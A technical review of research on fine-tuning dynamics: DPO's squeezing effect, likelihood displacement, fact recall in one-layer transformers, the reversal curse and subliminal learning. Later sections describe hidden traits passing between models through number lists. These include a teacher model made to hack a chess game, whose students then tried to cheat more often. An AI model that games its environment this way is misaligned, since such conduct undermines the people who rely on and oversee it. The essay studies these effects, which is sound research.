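$$\frac{\Delta\pi_i}{\pi_i}\approx s\Big[\pi_i-\Big(\sum_j\pi_j^2-\pi_y\Big)\Big]$$

A response therefore gains only if its probability exceeds the quantity in round brackets. In the example, this threshold is 0.528, and only A's probability exceeds it. If all four responses were equally likely, the threshold would be zero and the three that were not rejected would gain equally. If A were the rejected response, the threshold would be negative and B, C and D would all gain.

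The squeeze is stronger when the model concentrates its probability on a few answers, because the sum of squares is then larger. It is also stronger when the rejected answer is already unlikely, because less is subtracted from that sum. Ren and Sutherland prove that a step of any size always lowers the probability of the rejected answer and raises that of the most likely other answer.

This could explain why DPO tends to work better on responses the model has just written itself. Those responses are usually fairly likely, whereas a fixed dataset often contains rejected responses, written by people or other models, that the model being trained would almost never produce.

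However, the example leaves out the upward push on the chosen response. If B is chosen and D rejected in the same step, the terms proportional to the current probabilities cancel. B's logit rises by 1, D's falls by 1, and B's probability doubles to 0.41. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge this cancellation and argue that squeezing still dominates when the two pushes act on dissimilar texts. Once two real responses differ at one token, their later tokens follow different text, so the terms no longer cancel exactly. But the push on the rejected text then affects the chosen text only through the kernel, so the softmax alone cannot determine whether the chosen response's probability will fall.

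### Tests on language models

Ren and Sutherland fine-tuned Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion weights and Qwen1.5 models with 500 million and 1.8 billion. They trained on 5,000 examples from each of two preference datasets, Anthropic-HH and UltraFeedback. For 500 of the prompts, they also wrote or generated other responses, including rephrasings of the chosen and rejected ones, answers to different questions, and scrambled words. They tracked the average log-probability of each kind of response.

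In supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses, the theory predicts that similar responses will also become more probable, while dissimilar ones will become less probable because all probabilities must sum to one. The probability of scrambled words did fall throughout, but that of rephrasings and other ordinary English rose at first and then fell. Ren and Sutherland attribute this reversal to the shrinking loss gradient, which weakens the upward effect on similar responses. Their explanation is incomplete because the downward effect comes from the same gradient and should weaken with it. The gradient's direction or the kernel must also have changed.

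Fine-tuning also made the chosen answer to one training question more likely as an answer to others. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this is how fine-tuning creates some hallucinations, in which a model answers one question with material from another. That may be right, but the chosen answers still had log-probabilities below −100 when paired with the wrong question, so the model would almost never produce one in full.

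Under DPO, the chosen response typically gained probability briefly and then lost it. The other responses fell faster than the chosen one, in the order the kernel suggests: the rejected response fell fastest, followed by its rephrasings and then by rephrasings of the chosen response.

To find where the missing probability went, Ren and Sutherland took the most likely token at every position of the chosen response, given the actual tokens before it. The total log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs of DPO, while the log-probability of the chosen response had risen only from −130 to −90 in supervised fine-tuning. The increase confirms that the model's predictions became more concentrated, as the theory predicts. It doesn't show that any particular response became more likely, because these top tokens may not form a text that the model would write.

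In *Gradient-Gated DPO*, Mouiche and Bahi (2026) trained Pythia-410M with DPO on Anthropic-HH. The log-probability of the chosen responses fell by 11.90 and that of the rejected responses by 26.35, while that of the most likely response rose by 5.85. DPO thus widened the gap between the chosen and rejected responses by 14.45 log units, even though it made the chosen response about 150,000 times less likely.

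### What came first

The squeezing effect explains three findings that were already known when Ren and Sutherland posted the first version of their paper in July 2024. The central one is that the probabilities of chosen responses fall, which three groups, led by Pal, Rafailov and Tajwar, reported between February and April of that year. Rafailov's group also found that the fall is worse after longer supervised fine-tuning, which the theory attributes to more concentrated predictions. The third finding is the advantage of training on the model's own responses.

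The rise in the top tokens' probability is closer to a prediction, because the theory implies which tokens must gain probability, although the theory and the observation appeared in the same paper.

The remedy that Ren and Sutherland derived from their theory is a better test of it. If DPO does the most damage by pushing down unlikely responses, making the rejected responses more likely beforehand should help. They therefore included both the chosen and the rejected responses in supervised fine-tuning, then ran DPO as usual. Without the theory, few people would have risked training a model on bad answers to improve it.

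They tested the new method on Qwen1.5-1.8B and had two other language models judge its results against those of the standard procedure. The table shows how often each judge preferred the new method on about 1,000 test prompts.

| Epochs of DPO | GPT-3.5 Turbo as judge | Claude 3 Haiku as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47% | 47% |
| 2 | 65% | 52% |
| 4 | 69% | 60% |
| 6 | 67% | 54% |

The new method was slightly worse before DPO and better afterward, as the theory predicts. The size of the benefit varies considerably between judges, and with this many prompts, 52% is not clearly different from a tie.

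Mouiche and Bahi repeated the experiment on Pythia-410M and got less favorable results. They compared the remedy with several modified versions of DPO, and the table gives the changes in log units.

| Method | Gap between chosen and rejected | Chosen | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| Training on rejected responses first | +8.86 | −12.20 | −20.27 |
| DPO-Shift | +14.81 | −10.60 | −25.07 |
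| IPO | +8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | +7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |
| Gate-DPO | +8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |

Training on rejected responses before DPO reduced the fall in probability of unrelated responses by about a quarter, but it did not reduce the fall for chosen responses. The theory seems to describe unrelated responses better than the chosen responses that DPO is meant to promote.

Gate-DPO is Mouiche and Bahi's own method. It multiplies the rejected response's term in the loss by

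$$g=\sigma\big(50\,[\,q-0.10\,]\big)$$

where $q$ is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the rejected response's tokens. The factor is one half at $q=0.10$, nearly 1 for likely responses and less than 0.01 for extremely unlikely ones. DPO thus stops pushing on a rejected response once it has become unlikely, which is exactly when the squeezing effect should be worst. The method raised the probability of chosen responses instead of lowering it, and Mouiche and Bahi report improvements on models of up to 7 billion weights.

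This supports the theory, but not decisively, because the gate also slows the growth of the gap inside the loss, which keeps the upward push on the chosen response strong for longer. IPO and Cal-DPO, which limit the growth of the gap regardless of whether the rejected response is unlikely, also removed most or all of the decline. However, DPO-Shift, which reduces the rejected term for all pairs alike, barely helped.

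### Similar responses

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) give a rival explanation for the same decline. They call the decline *likelihood displacement* and attribute it to similarity between the chosen and rejected responses, as measured by the model's hidden states. In the worst cases, probability moves from the chosen response to one with the opposite meaning, so training a model to refuse unsafe requests can make it more likely to comply.

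The two accounts emphasize different factors of the same formula. If only the output layer is trained, the kernel between a position in the chosen response and one in the rejected response is the inner product of their hidden states. The downward push on the rejected response affects the chosen one in proportion to this inner product. If the hidden states are perpendicular, the push doesn't affect the chosen response, no matter how strong the squeeze is.

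When two responses differ in a single word, DPO pushes the tokens after that word up in the chosen response and down in the rejected one, so the two pushes largely cancel. Pal and colleagues analyzed this case and found that the chosen response's later tokens are certain to lose probability.

Razin's group used their theory to define a score for each training pair, called the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. The score identified the pairs that contributed to the displacement, and removing those with high scores prevented the loss of refusals. This is good evidence for the role of similarity, because they used the theory to choose which data to remove. Developers can also use the score to clean their data without changing the training method.

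The squeezing and similarity theories lead to different advice about which rejected responses to avoid in the training data. The squeezing theory predicts that the most harmful are those the model would almost never write, such as irrelevant or badly garbled ones. The similarity theory predicts that they are near copies of the chosen response. A decisive experiment would independently vary how likely the model is to write the rejected response and how similar that response is to the chosen one. The success of existing remedies does not show which theory is right, because weakening the push on rejected responses should help under either.

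Ren and Sutherland regard the accounts as compatible and leave the remaining discrepancy to future work. I expect both factors to matter. The formula multiplies them, so a useful forecast would require knowing which one varies more between real training pairs.

*Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) offers a simpler explanation based on the loss itself. It points out that the DPO loss approaches its minimum as the rejected response's probability approaches zero, whatever happens to the chosen response. It also notes that the loss becomes steeper as a function of the rejected probability as that probability nears zero. The first point explains why the chosen response's probability can fall under DPO, but not why it does. The second is less persuasive because the softmax cancels this steepness, so the gradient with respect to the logits stays bounded.

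Still, their analysis led to a fix that replaces the rejected response's probability $\pi$ with the mixture $\lambda\pi+(1-\lambda)\pi_0$, which can't fall to zero. For a single pair, they prove that the chosen response keeps at least a fraction $1-\lambda$ of its original probability as long as the loss falls at every step.

### Larger models and images

*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) applies the decomposition to models that process both images and text. Like Gate-DPO, its method weakens the push on a rejected response when its average log-probability per token is low. The paper tests the method on Qwen2.5-VL-72B, by far the largest model in this line of work, and averages results over five runs.

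Ordinary DPO scored 71.1% on MMMU, a set of questions about images from many academic subjects, slightly below the 71.8% of supervised fine-tuning. The new method scored 74.6%. On MMBench, a broader test of image understanding, DPO scored 84.9%, no better than the original model, while the new method scored 89.6%. Based on further experiments, Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the benefit to the weaker push on unlikely responses. The theory therefore helped them design a better method for a model 25 times the size of the largest model Ren and Sutherland had tested it on. However, higher scores are only indirect evidence for the mechanism.

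Zhang's group also add a first stage, similar to Ren and Sutherland's remedy, that is supposed to keep rejected responses from becoming too unlikely. As written, though, the penalty makes them less likely, because it applies when their negative log-likelihood is below a threshold, meaning they are too likely. Unless this is a misprint, the first stage does not test the remedy.

*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* treats squeezing and likelihood displacement as the same effect, and traces it to errors that grow fastest in directions where the loss curves most. The paper's proposed fix adjusts only the output layer, and the paper reports consistent improvements on models of up to 7 billion weights.

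*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) extends the decomposition to GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares several of the model's own answers to a question. Ren uses the kernel rather than the softmax, measuring the influence between tokens to find the parts of a wrong answer that training should not penalize because doing so would hold back the correct answers. Sparing those tokens improved average math scores on several Qwen2.5 models. The same one-step reasoning also appears in explanations of how one model can pass its traits to another.

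### A blind prediction for near-synonyms

In the four-response example, the step changed each logit separately. In a real network, training also changes the hidden state from which the output layer computes all the logits, so tokens with similar output vectors tend to rise together. *Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Prakash and Dontabhaktuni, 2026) studies what happens when the correct word has a near-synonym, such as "shame" where "guilt" would also fit.

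Let $\rho$ be the inner product of the two words' vectors, scaled to length 1. While both words are still unlikely, the gap between their logits grows at a rate of approximately

$$\eta\,(1-\rho)$$

For "longing" and "yearning" in SmolLM-360M, $\rho$ is about 0.85, so the gap grows about 15% as fast as it would if the vectors were perpendicular.

Prakash and Dontabhaktuni measure success with a score that also credits each word for the probability of words with similar vectors. This score is stricter than comparing the two words' probabilities, so a word can be more likely than its competitor and still fail. In one step of training on "longing", the score jumped by 0.69 while the gap between the logits grew by only 0.009. Such jumps, which resemble phase transitions, also occurred in a model whose word vectors were frozen. Prakash and Dontabhaktuni conclude that the jumps come from the softmax,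 which can turn a small change in logits into a large change in probabilities.

They then looked for the critical learning rate, above which the correct word wins within a fixed amount of training. In their data, the correct word won when the learning rate multiplied by $\rho$ exceeded a threshold specific to each model. For LoRA, they predicted the threshold for GPT-Neo-125M, a model they had not used to develop the rule, before fine-tuning it.

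The prediction took three steps. The distribution of GPT-Neo's word vectors resembled that of three models they had already studied. In those three, the standard learning rate times $\rho$ was on average 1.70 times the threshold. For GPT-Neo, $\rho$ averaged 0.971 and the standard rate was 0.0001, so the threshold should be

$$\frac{0.971\times0.0001}{1.70}=0.0000571$$

The measured value was 0.0000583, so the prediction was off by 2.1%. It was a numerical prediction made before the measurement, which is rare in the theory of fine-tuning.

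The accuracy is probably partly luck. The ratio of 1.70 is an average of 0.90, 1.37 and 2.83, and using any one of these alone would give a prediction between 0.000034 and 0.000108. Averaging the three known thresholds gives 0.0000529, which is also within 10% of the measured value. The rule also does not follow from the theory. The derived growth rate depends on $1-\rho$, while the threshold rule uses $\rho$, and Prakash and Dontabhaktuni say they found the rule in the data. The accurate prediction therefore supports an empirical regularity more than it supports the simplified model.

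They also say that their results are narrow in scope. The experiments use ten hand-picked sentences, and the five models from which they developed the rule have at most 410 million weights. They call the 2.1% error a single data point and warn against applying the numbers to general instruction tuning without measuring them again.

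## One-layer transformers and the learning of facts

Fine-tuning on questions and answers can make a language model better or worse at recalling facts from pretraining. It can also lead the model to draw conclusions that no training sentence states, though the model misses others that seem just as obvious. Theorists have reproduced several of these effects in one-layer transformers.

### What one layer keeps

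The analyses reduce a fact to three tokens: a subject $s$ ("Marie Curie"), a relation $r$ ("was born in") and an answer $a$ ("Warsaw"). Each token has a fixed vector, usually perpendicular to every other token's, so no two names resemble each other. A question consists of a subject and a format token $p$, which stands for wording such as "Where was ... born?" The model gives each possible answer a score, or logit:

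$$\text{scores}=\alpha_s\,Ws+\alpha_p\,Wp$$

The matrix $W$ turns a token into a list of scores, and attention supplies the weights $\alpha_s$ and $\alpha_p$, which sum to one. Some versions add a feed-forward layer, where large models seem to store most of their facts.

A one-layer transformer cannot look up one fact and then use it to look up another, as it would need to do to find that Curie was born in Warsaw and then name Warsaw's mayor. It also has no earlier layer to combine the tokens of a longer name, so these theories represent every person and place as a single token.

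### Reaching facts that fine-tuning leaves out

Fine-tuning on some facts often helps a model answer questions about others. In *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers*, Xu and Chen (2025) derive when this should happen in a model with attention and a feed-forward layer. Their pretraining sentences state each common fact with $K$ different phrases, drawn from $R$ equivalent phrases such as "was born in", "comes from" and "hails from". The model learns to predict a phrase from the subject, and the answer from the subject and phrase together. The fine-tuning questions replace the phrase with the format token.

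At first the model gets these questions wrong, because in pretraining a phrase always came after the subject. Xu and Chen describe fine-tuning as turning the question format into a trigger for the stored relation features. The signs of their gradients give a more concrete picture, in which fine-tuning trains the format token $p$ to suppress the phrases. Suppose "Marie Curie" contributes a score of 3 to "was born in" and 2 to "Warsaw". If fine-tuning on other people makes $p$ contribute −2 to "was born in", the phrase's score drops to 1 and the model outputs "Warsaw", although no fine-tuning example mentioned Curie. But if nobody in the fine-tuning data had appeared with that phrase in pretraining, $p$ doesn't suppress it, and the model cannot produce the stored birthplace.

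Fine-tuning therefore has to cover the phrases, not the facts. With $n$ fine-tuning facts, the theorem bounds the error rate on the remaining facts:

$$\text{error}\le R\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{nK^2}{2R^2}\right)$$

For 100 phrases and one phrase per fact, the bound falls below 5% only at about 152,000 facts. With five phrases per fact, it does so at about 6,100. Covering every phrase should take far fewer facts than this. If facts use phrases at random, about 760 facts with one phrase each, or 150 with five each, would include every phrase at least once with 95% probability. The theorem is therefore useful for predicting the direction of each effect but not its size.

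When $nK$ is instead small compared with $R$, the error stays above a fixed level. Xu and Chen call this hallucination, but their theorem counts any wrong token as an error, and here the wrong token would often be a phrase rather than a false birthplace. Another of their results looks more like real hallucination. If fine-tuning goes on too long, the format token itself starts to favor the answers in the fine-tuning data, whatever the subject.

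The theory also suggests why LoRA can work for this purpose. Most of the early weight change concerns the single token $p$, so a rank-1 update captures most of it, although the theorem requires more fine-tuning facts in that case.

In 2023, Allen-Zhu and Li trained small models on biographies of invented people and found that fine-tuning extracts facts much better if pretraining presents them in several wordings. Xu and Chen designed their data to imitate this, so their theory explains the benefit of several phrases after the fact. Their prediction that accuracy falls as the number of equivalent phrases grows is new, and it held in their one-layer model and in a 12-layer GPT-2, both trained on artificial five-token sequences.

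They also pretrained GPT-2 on sentences about films and their directors, and its accuracy on films absent from fine-tuning rose with both $K$ and $n$. The evidence from Llama-3.2-1B, the largest model they tested, is weaker because they varied neither quantity. Its accuracy was 26.4% after fine-tuning on the capitals of places with popular Wikipedia pages and 20.9% after fine-tuning on those of places with less popular pages. This agrees with the theory, but fine-tuning on well-known facts could help for another reason.

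### Learning to ignore the subject

Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, proposed such a reason a year earlier. They define the *salience* of a fact as the score that the subject alone gives to the right answer, $a^\top Ws$, and prove that it grows with the number of times the fact appears in pretraining.

Salience determines how much attention a fact needs. Suppose the wording of a question about someone's occupation contributes a score of 3 to "actor", a common answer. Two chemists have saliences of 10 and 4. The table gives the scores of "chemist" and "actor" for each chemist.

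| Attention to the name | Famous chemist | Obscure chemist |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.0 / 1.5 | 2.0 / 1.5 |
| 30% | 3.0 / 2.1 | 1.2 / 2.1 |

With 30% of the attention on the name, the model calls the obscure chemist an actor, although $W$ still contains the right answer.

Fine-tuning shifts the attention. Let $\pi$ be the model's current probabilities for the answers. Each step changes the attention to the subject in proportion to

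$$(a-\pi)^\top Ws-(a-\pi)^\top Wp$$

The first term measures how well the subject predicts the right answer compared with the model's current prediction, and the second does the same for the wording. For an obscure actor, the wording predicts "actor" better than the name does, so the step moves attention to the wording. Every question about occupations contains the same format token, so the step also reduces attention to all other names. Training on famous people has the opposite effect.

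The theory thus predicts that a model will answer questions about obscure people better if it is trained on famous ones. To test this, Ghosal and colleagues took questions about countries, sports and occupations whose answers were all "USA", "soccer" or "actor". They split the questions into a popular half, with subjects such as Chrysler, and an unpopular half. They then tested the models only on questions with other answers. Training on the popular half gave 44.5% accuracy, and training on the unpopular half gave 37.4%. The two did about equally well on the most popular fifth of the test questions, and the difference appeared on less popular ones, as the theory implies.

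Similar gaps of about 4 to 7 points appeared on three ordinary question sets with Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. On history questions from MMLU, Llama scored 61.4% after fine-tuning on the half it had learned best in pretraining, 55.6% after fine-tuning on the other half and 58.8% after fine-tuning on both halves.

Ghosal and colleagues had first noticed the effect in simulations, and other researchers reported a similar one at about the same time. The predicted change in attention was a harder test of the theory. Llama's attention to the subject did fall after training on unpopular facts, but this is only a correlation, and training with only three possible answers makes it unusually easy to guess the answer from the wording.

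### Tests of the attention mechanism

Later experiments used facts that were new to the model, the extreme case of low salience. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, invented 3,000 people in the style of Allen-Zhu and Li, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a major. They further pretrained Qwen2.5-1.5B on about 2,000 of them, then fine-tuned it on questions. When every fine-tuning question about majors concerned a person new to the model, its accuracy on the majors of people it had already learned about fell from 51.9% to 24.4%. Accuracy on the other three attributes fell much less.

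Three of their findings fit the theory closely. As new facts took up more of the data, accuracy and attention to names both fell. Even a few new facts did serious damage if the data contained no familiar facts of the same kind. This is expected if each kind of question has its own format token and nothing else restores attention to the name. Adding familiar facts at the end of training restored both the attention and most of the accuracy.

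The damage also spread more through shared wording than through shared meaning. After training on one reasoning task with new facts, accuracy fell by 16.6 points on tasks with similar wording but a different meaning, and by 6.7 points on tasks with the same meaning in different words. In the one-layer model, too, the damage spreads through tokens that questions share.

Dang and colleagues intervened on attention directly by adding a penalty that kept the outputs of the attention layers close to their original values. This substantially reduced the damage, including on questions drawn from Wikipedia about real people and places. But on those same questions, attention to the names fell further than it had without the penalty, so lower attention to names cannot be the whole explanation. They report that checks on models of up to 32 billion weights support their main findings.

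*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) presents stronger evidence against attention as the main cause. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 facts it could already recall reliably and 8,000 it could not recall, then tested it on other facts it could recall reliably before fine-tuning.

| Weights trained | New facts learned | Other known facts still correct |
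|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| All | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| All, with no new facts in the data | – | 95.8% |

Freezing the attention weights made almost no difference to the harm, which suggests that changes to those weights did not cause it. Attention to names could still have fallen, because the feed-forward layers change the inputs that later attention layers receive.

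A second experiment is harder to reconcile with the theory. Kaplan and colleagues taught the model invented facts about places with either city-like names, such as "Bergadena", or random codes. Forgetting increased with the number of city-like names, but the codes caused almost none, even with a million new facts. In the one-layer theory, both kinds of name start with no salience, so both should draw attention away from subjects equally. The theory probably fails here because it represents all names as perpendicular vectors. In a real model, an invented city has a similar representation to real cities, so a weight change that stores a fact about the invented city also disturbs facts about real ones. Kaplan and colleagues report the same trends in two models with 7 and 8 billion weights.

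The two mechanisms may dominate under different conditions. Half of the training facts in the table above were familiar, and in Ghosal and colleagues' theory such facts counteract the loss of attention. Dang and colleagues found the worst damage where familiar facts were missing. Training only the attention weights on data without familiar facts would be a fairer test.

### The reversal curse

Berglund and colleagues reported in 2023 that a language model trained on "A is B" often cannot infer "B is A". For example, a model can learn that Alice's husband is Bob but fail to name Bob's wife. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) explains this failure, called the *reversal curse*, by tracking how the weights change during training.

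$W$ can be viewed as a table with one row for each name in the input and one column for each name the model can output. Training on "Alice's husband is Bob" raises the entry in Alice's row and Bob's column, and lowers the other entries in Alice's row. The reverse question depends on the entry in Bob's row and Alice's column, which this step does not change. Zhu and colleagues prove that the model can learn the trained direction almost perfectly while its answer to the reverse question remains no better than a random guess. They prove a similar result for an even simpler model that starts from pretrained weights, as long as those weights encode almost no preference about the new pairs.

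The same argument applies to chains of facts. Training on "A leads to B" and "B leads to C" in separate sentences raises two entries of the table, but not the one that links A directly to C. A model can still get from A to C by writing out the intermediate step, which Zhu and colleagues offer as one reason why step-by-step reasoning helps.

The proof drastically simplifies attention by assuming that the last input token does not attend to itself, so in a three-token sentence the relation has no effect on the prediction. Such a model could never learn that "wife" reverses "husband", however many couples it saw in both directions. The accompanying experiment is more informative than the theorem because it used a network that could take the relation into account. Zhu and colleagues trained a 24-layer GPT-2 from scratch on 140 pairs of artificial tokens in both directions and 60 pairs in only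 one. The network still did no better than chance on the missing directions of the 60 pairs. The curse disappeared when the fact was in the prompt instead of the training data.

All of this explains an effect already known in large models, and the main tests use small networks without pretraining on language.

### A simplification that removes the phenomenon

Models fail at reversal but often succeed at another kind of inference. Suppose fine-tuning teaches a model that Ana lives in Paris and speaks French, and that Raul lives in Paris. The model may answer that Raul speaks French, although no training sentence mentions his language. Researchers call this *out-of-context reasoning* because the premises are in the training data, not in the prompt.

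In *Generalization or Hallucination?*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested whether models also make this inference when it is unjustified. They assigned each invented person one of five cities and one of five languages, but included the language in the training data for only 20% of the people. In other versions, they paired cities with the wrong languages or linked unrelated facts, such as a person's sport and favorite music. The table gives the average rank of the expected answer among the ten candidates, where 0 means first place.

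| Model | City, true language | City, wrong language | Country, programming language | Profession, color | Sport, music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1.64 | 0.56 |
| OLMo-7B | 0.07 | 1.33 | 0.15 | 1.84 | 0.17 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 0.13 | 4.55 | 3.63 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.00 | 2.10 | 1.48 | 1.15 | 1.28 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.00 | 1.18 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

A model that had learned only to answer with a language, and guessed which one, would average 2. Of the 20 results for unjustified links, 17 are better than that, though several only slightly. The models do much better on true pairs, which Huang and colleagues attribute to knowledge from pretraining.

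They then looked for the smallest model that makes such inferences. In a real transformer, two matrices do the job that $W$ does above, a value matrix and an output matrix:

$$W=W_OW_V^\top$$

Theorists often merge the two matrices into one, as Ghosal's and Zhu's groups did. With large enough matrices, the merged and separate versions can express exactly the same functions, but they generalized differently when Huang and colleagues trained both on 80 names, with both facts given for one name in four. The version with separate matrices inferred every missing fact, while the merged version fitted the training data perfectly and inferred none.

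The difference comes from which solution gradient descent finds. Once the model gets every training example right, cross-entropy keeps enlarging the weights. Their direction approaches one that keeps the right answers ahead by a fixed margin with the smallest possible weights. In the merged version, "smallest" refers to the sum of the squared entries of $W$. With separate matrices, it refers to the squared entries of $W_O$ and $W_V$, and for a given product

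$$\min_{W_OW_V^\top=W}\tfrac12\left(\|W_O\|_F^2+\|W_V\|_F^2\right)=\|W\|_*$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries, and $\|W\|_*$ is the *nuclear norm*, the sum of the singular values of $W$. Minimizing the nuclear norm favors low-rank matrices, whose rows and columns repeat the same few patterns.

A small example shows what this does to Raul. Let the columns stand for Ana and Raul, and the rows for "Paris" and "French". To keep things simple, suppose that training fixes the three known scores at 1:

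$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&x\end{pmatrix}$$

The sum of squares is $3+x^2$, which is smallest at $x=0$, so the merged model learns nothing about Raul's language. For $x$ up to 1, the nuclear norm is

$$\|W\|_*=\sqrt{4+(1-x)^2}$$

and above 1 it only grows. It is therefore smallest at $x=1$, where Raul's column becomes a copy of Ana's and the model concludes that he speaks French.

If four people like Raul share a city with one person like Ana, the same calculation gives $x=1/2$. This agrees with the general theorem, which guarantees that the right answer leads by at least the square root of the ratio of people like Ana to people like Raul, or by at least 1 if that is smaller. The lead is above zero whenever the data contain at least one complete example, which could explain why the large models needed only a few. The calculation does not depend on whether living in Paris is a good reason to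 speak French. A link between sport and music gives the same matrix, so the theory predicts unjustified inferences as readily as sound ones. It does not predict the advantage of true pairs, because it leaves out pretraining.

With attention fixed, the merged model is linear in its weights, so the kernel theory of the linear regime describes it exactly. Splitting $W$ into two matrices makes the model nonlinear, because its output then depends on a product of weights, as in LoRA and the two-weight network. The split model also makes the inference. Huang and colleagues prove that the merged model never does better than guessing among the possible languages, even when its attention weights can change. Their proof that the split model makes the inference covers only fixed attention.

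### Does the reversal curse survive?

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* that merging the matrices did not cause the reversal curse in the analysis of Zhu's group. With separate matrices, a model trained only on "Alice's husband is Bob" still gives every possible wife of Bob the same score. The nuclear norm can complete a partly filled pattern, but the training data fill only one of the four entries that link Alice and Bob.

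One remedy is to add sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice" to the training data. They contain no information about marriages, but they fill two more entries, and minimizing the nuclear norm then favors a positive value for the fourth. Ma and colleagues prove that adding these sentences breaks the reversal curse in the one-layer model. The proof assumes that pretraining has given "husband" and "wife" exactly opposite vectors, which idealizes the regularities that researchers have found in real word vectors.

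They tested the idea by fine-tuning Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on 100 invented couples. Without the extra sentences, the model answered almost none of the reverse questions correctly. With the sentences worded as in the theory, it still never learned the reverse direction. It answered about half of the questions correctly only after they reworded the sentences about the wives as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" and repeated each original fact six times. In the one-layer theory, the two wordings lead to the same optimization problem and should work equally well. The theory correctly predicted that uninformative sentences can help, which few people would have guessed, but it did not predict that their wording would matter.

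The length of the names mattered too. Llama reached nearly 100% when single-token numbers replaced the names, about 50% with ordinary two-token names, and 10% with three-token names. The theory assumes single-token names, and its prediction held better as the experiment came closer to that assumption.

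## Hidden transfer of traits from one model to another

Fine-tuning can also teach a model a trait that no reader could find in the training data. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a language model trained only on lists of numbers came to prefer owls, because the "teacher" model that wrote the numbers preferred owls. They named the effect *subliminal learning* and published it in Nature in 2026. They also proved a theorem that explains the effect when the two models have the same starting weights. The theorem covers one small step of plain gradient descent on the teacher's full outputs, and experiments on language models differ in each of these respects.

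### A preference hidden in numbers

The experiment uses two copies of one model, a teacher and a student. The teacher receives a system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) such as "You love cats", and then continues lists of random numbers. The researchers discard every answer that contains anything other than numbers. They fine-tune the student on the remaining lists, without the system prompt, and then ask it for its favorite animal.

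Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) replicated this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*. The original model named cats in 3.1% of 2,000 answers. A control student trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher named them in 2.9%, while a student trained on numbers from a teacher biased toward cats named them in 91.1%.

The effect is not always so strong. In this Qwen model, Cloud's group had found it only for cats, penguins, pandas and phoenixes. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) also produced it for eagles, owls and wolves by changing the LoRA rank, but not for dolphins. The effect also depends on context. One student named wolves in 50.4% of answers with the system prompt used in its training, and in 12.9% without a system prompt.

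The student may also end up with a different preference from its teacher's. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, measured how much training raised the log-probability of each of 30 possible answers, such as colors. In 678 of 900 cases, another answer gained more than the one the teacher preferred. For example, a teacher told to prefer emerald could raise "green" more than "emerald".

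More worrying traits can spread in the same way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) made a teacher model cheat in a chess environment where the only way to win is to hack the game. Students trained on the teacher's number lists tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

### Why imitation pulls the student toward the teacher

Suppose the teacher and student both start from weights $\theta_0$, and one small training step changes the teacher's weights by $\Delta_T$. Let $J(x)$ be the matrix of gradients of the outputs on input $x$ with respect to the weights, taken at $\theta_0$. The teacher's outputs on $x$ change by about $J(x)\Delta_T$.

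The student now takes one step of gradient descent to match the teacher's outputs on some collection of inputs, using half the squared error as its loss. Its outputs initially differ from the teacher's by $J(x)\Delta_T$. As Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, writes it, the student's step is therefore approximately

$$\Delta_S=\eta\,F\,\Delta_T,\qquad F=\mathbb{E}_x\big[J(x)^\top J(x)\big]$$

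Taking the inner product with the teacher's change gives

$$\Delta_T\cdot\Delta_S=\eta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\|J(x)\Delta_T\|^2\big]\ge 0$$

The inner product of the student's step and the teacher's step is an average of squares, so it cannot be negative, and it is zero only if the teacher's step does not affect its outputs on any of the inputs. Imitation therefore cannot move the student against the teacher's change, whatever the inputs are. If the teacher's step was a gradient step on some task, the student's step also cannot raise the loss on that task, to first order.

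A small network shows the mechanism. It has one trainable weight $w$, two fixed weights $p$ and $q$, a task output $pwx$, and an unused extra output $qwx$. Suppose that initially $w=1$, $p=1$ and $q=-3$, and that training on the task raises the teacher's $w$ to 1.2. The teacher's extra output on the input $x=1$ then moves from −3 to −3.6. A student with the same starting weights can match that output only by raising its own $w$ to 1.2, which also gives it the teacher's task output.

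A student with $q=2$ would have to move $w$ to −1.8 to match the same number, so its task output would move in the wrong direction. A student with $q=-2$ would move $w$ to 1.8, which is too far but in the right direction. Identical starting weights are therefore sufficient for the student to move in the right direction, but not necessary.

The theorem also gives only the sign of the inner product, so a student could satisfy it and still learn too little for anyone to notice.

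### Digits learned from noise

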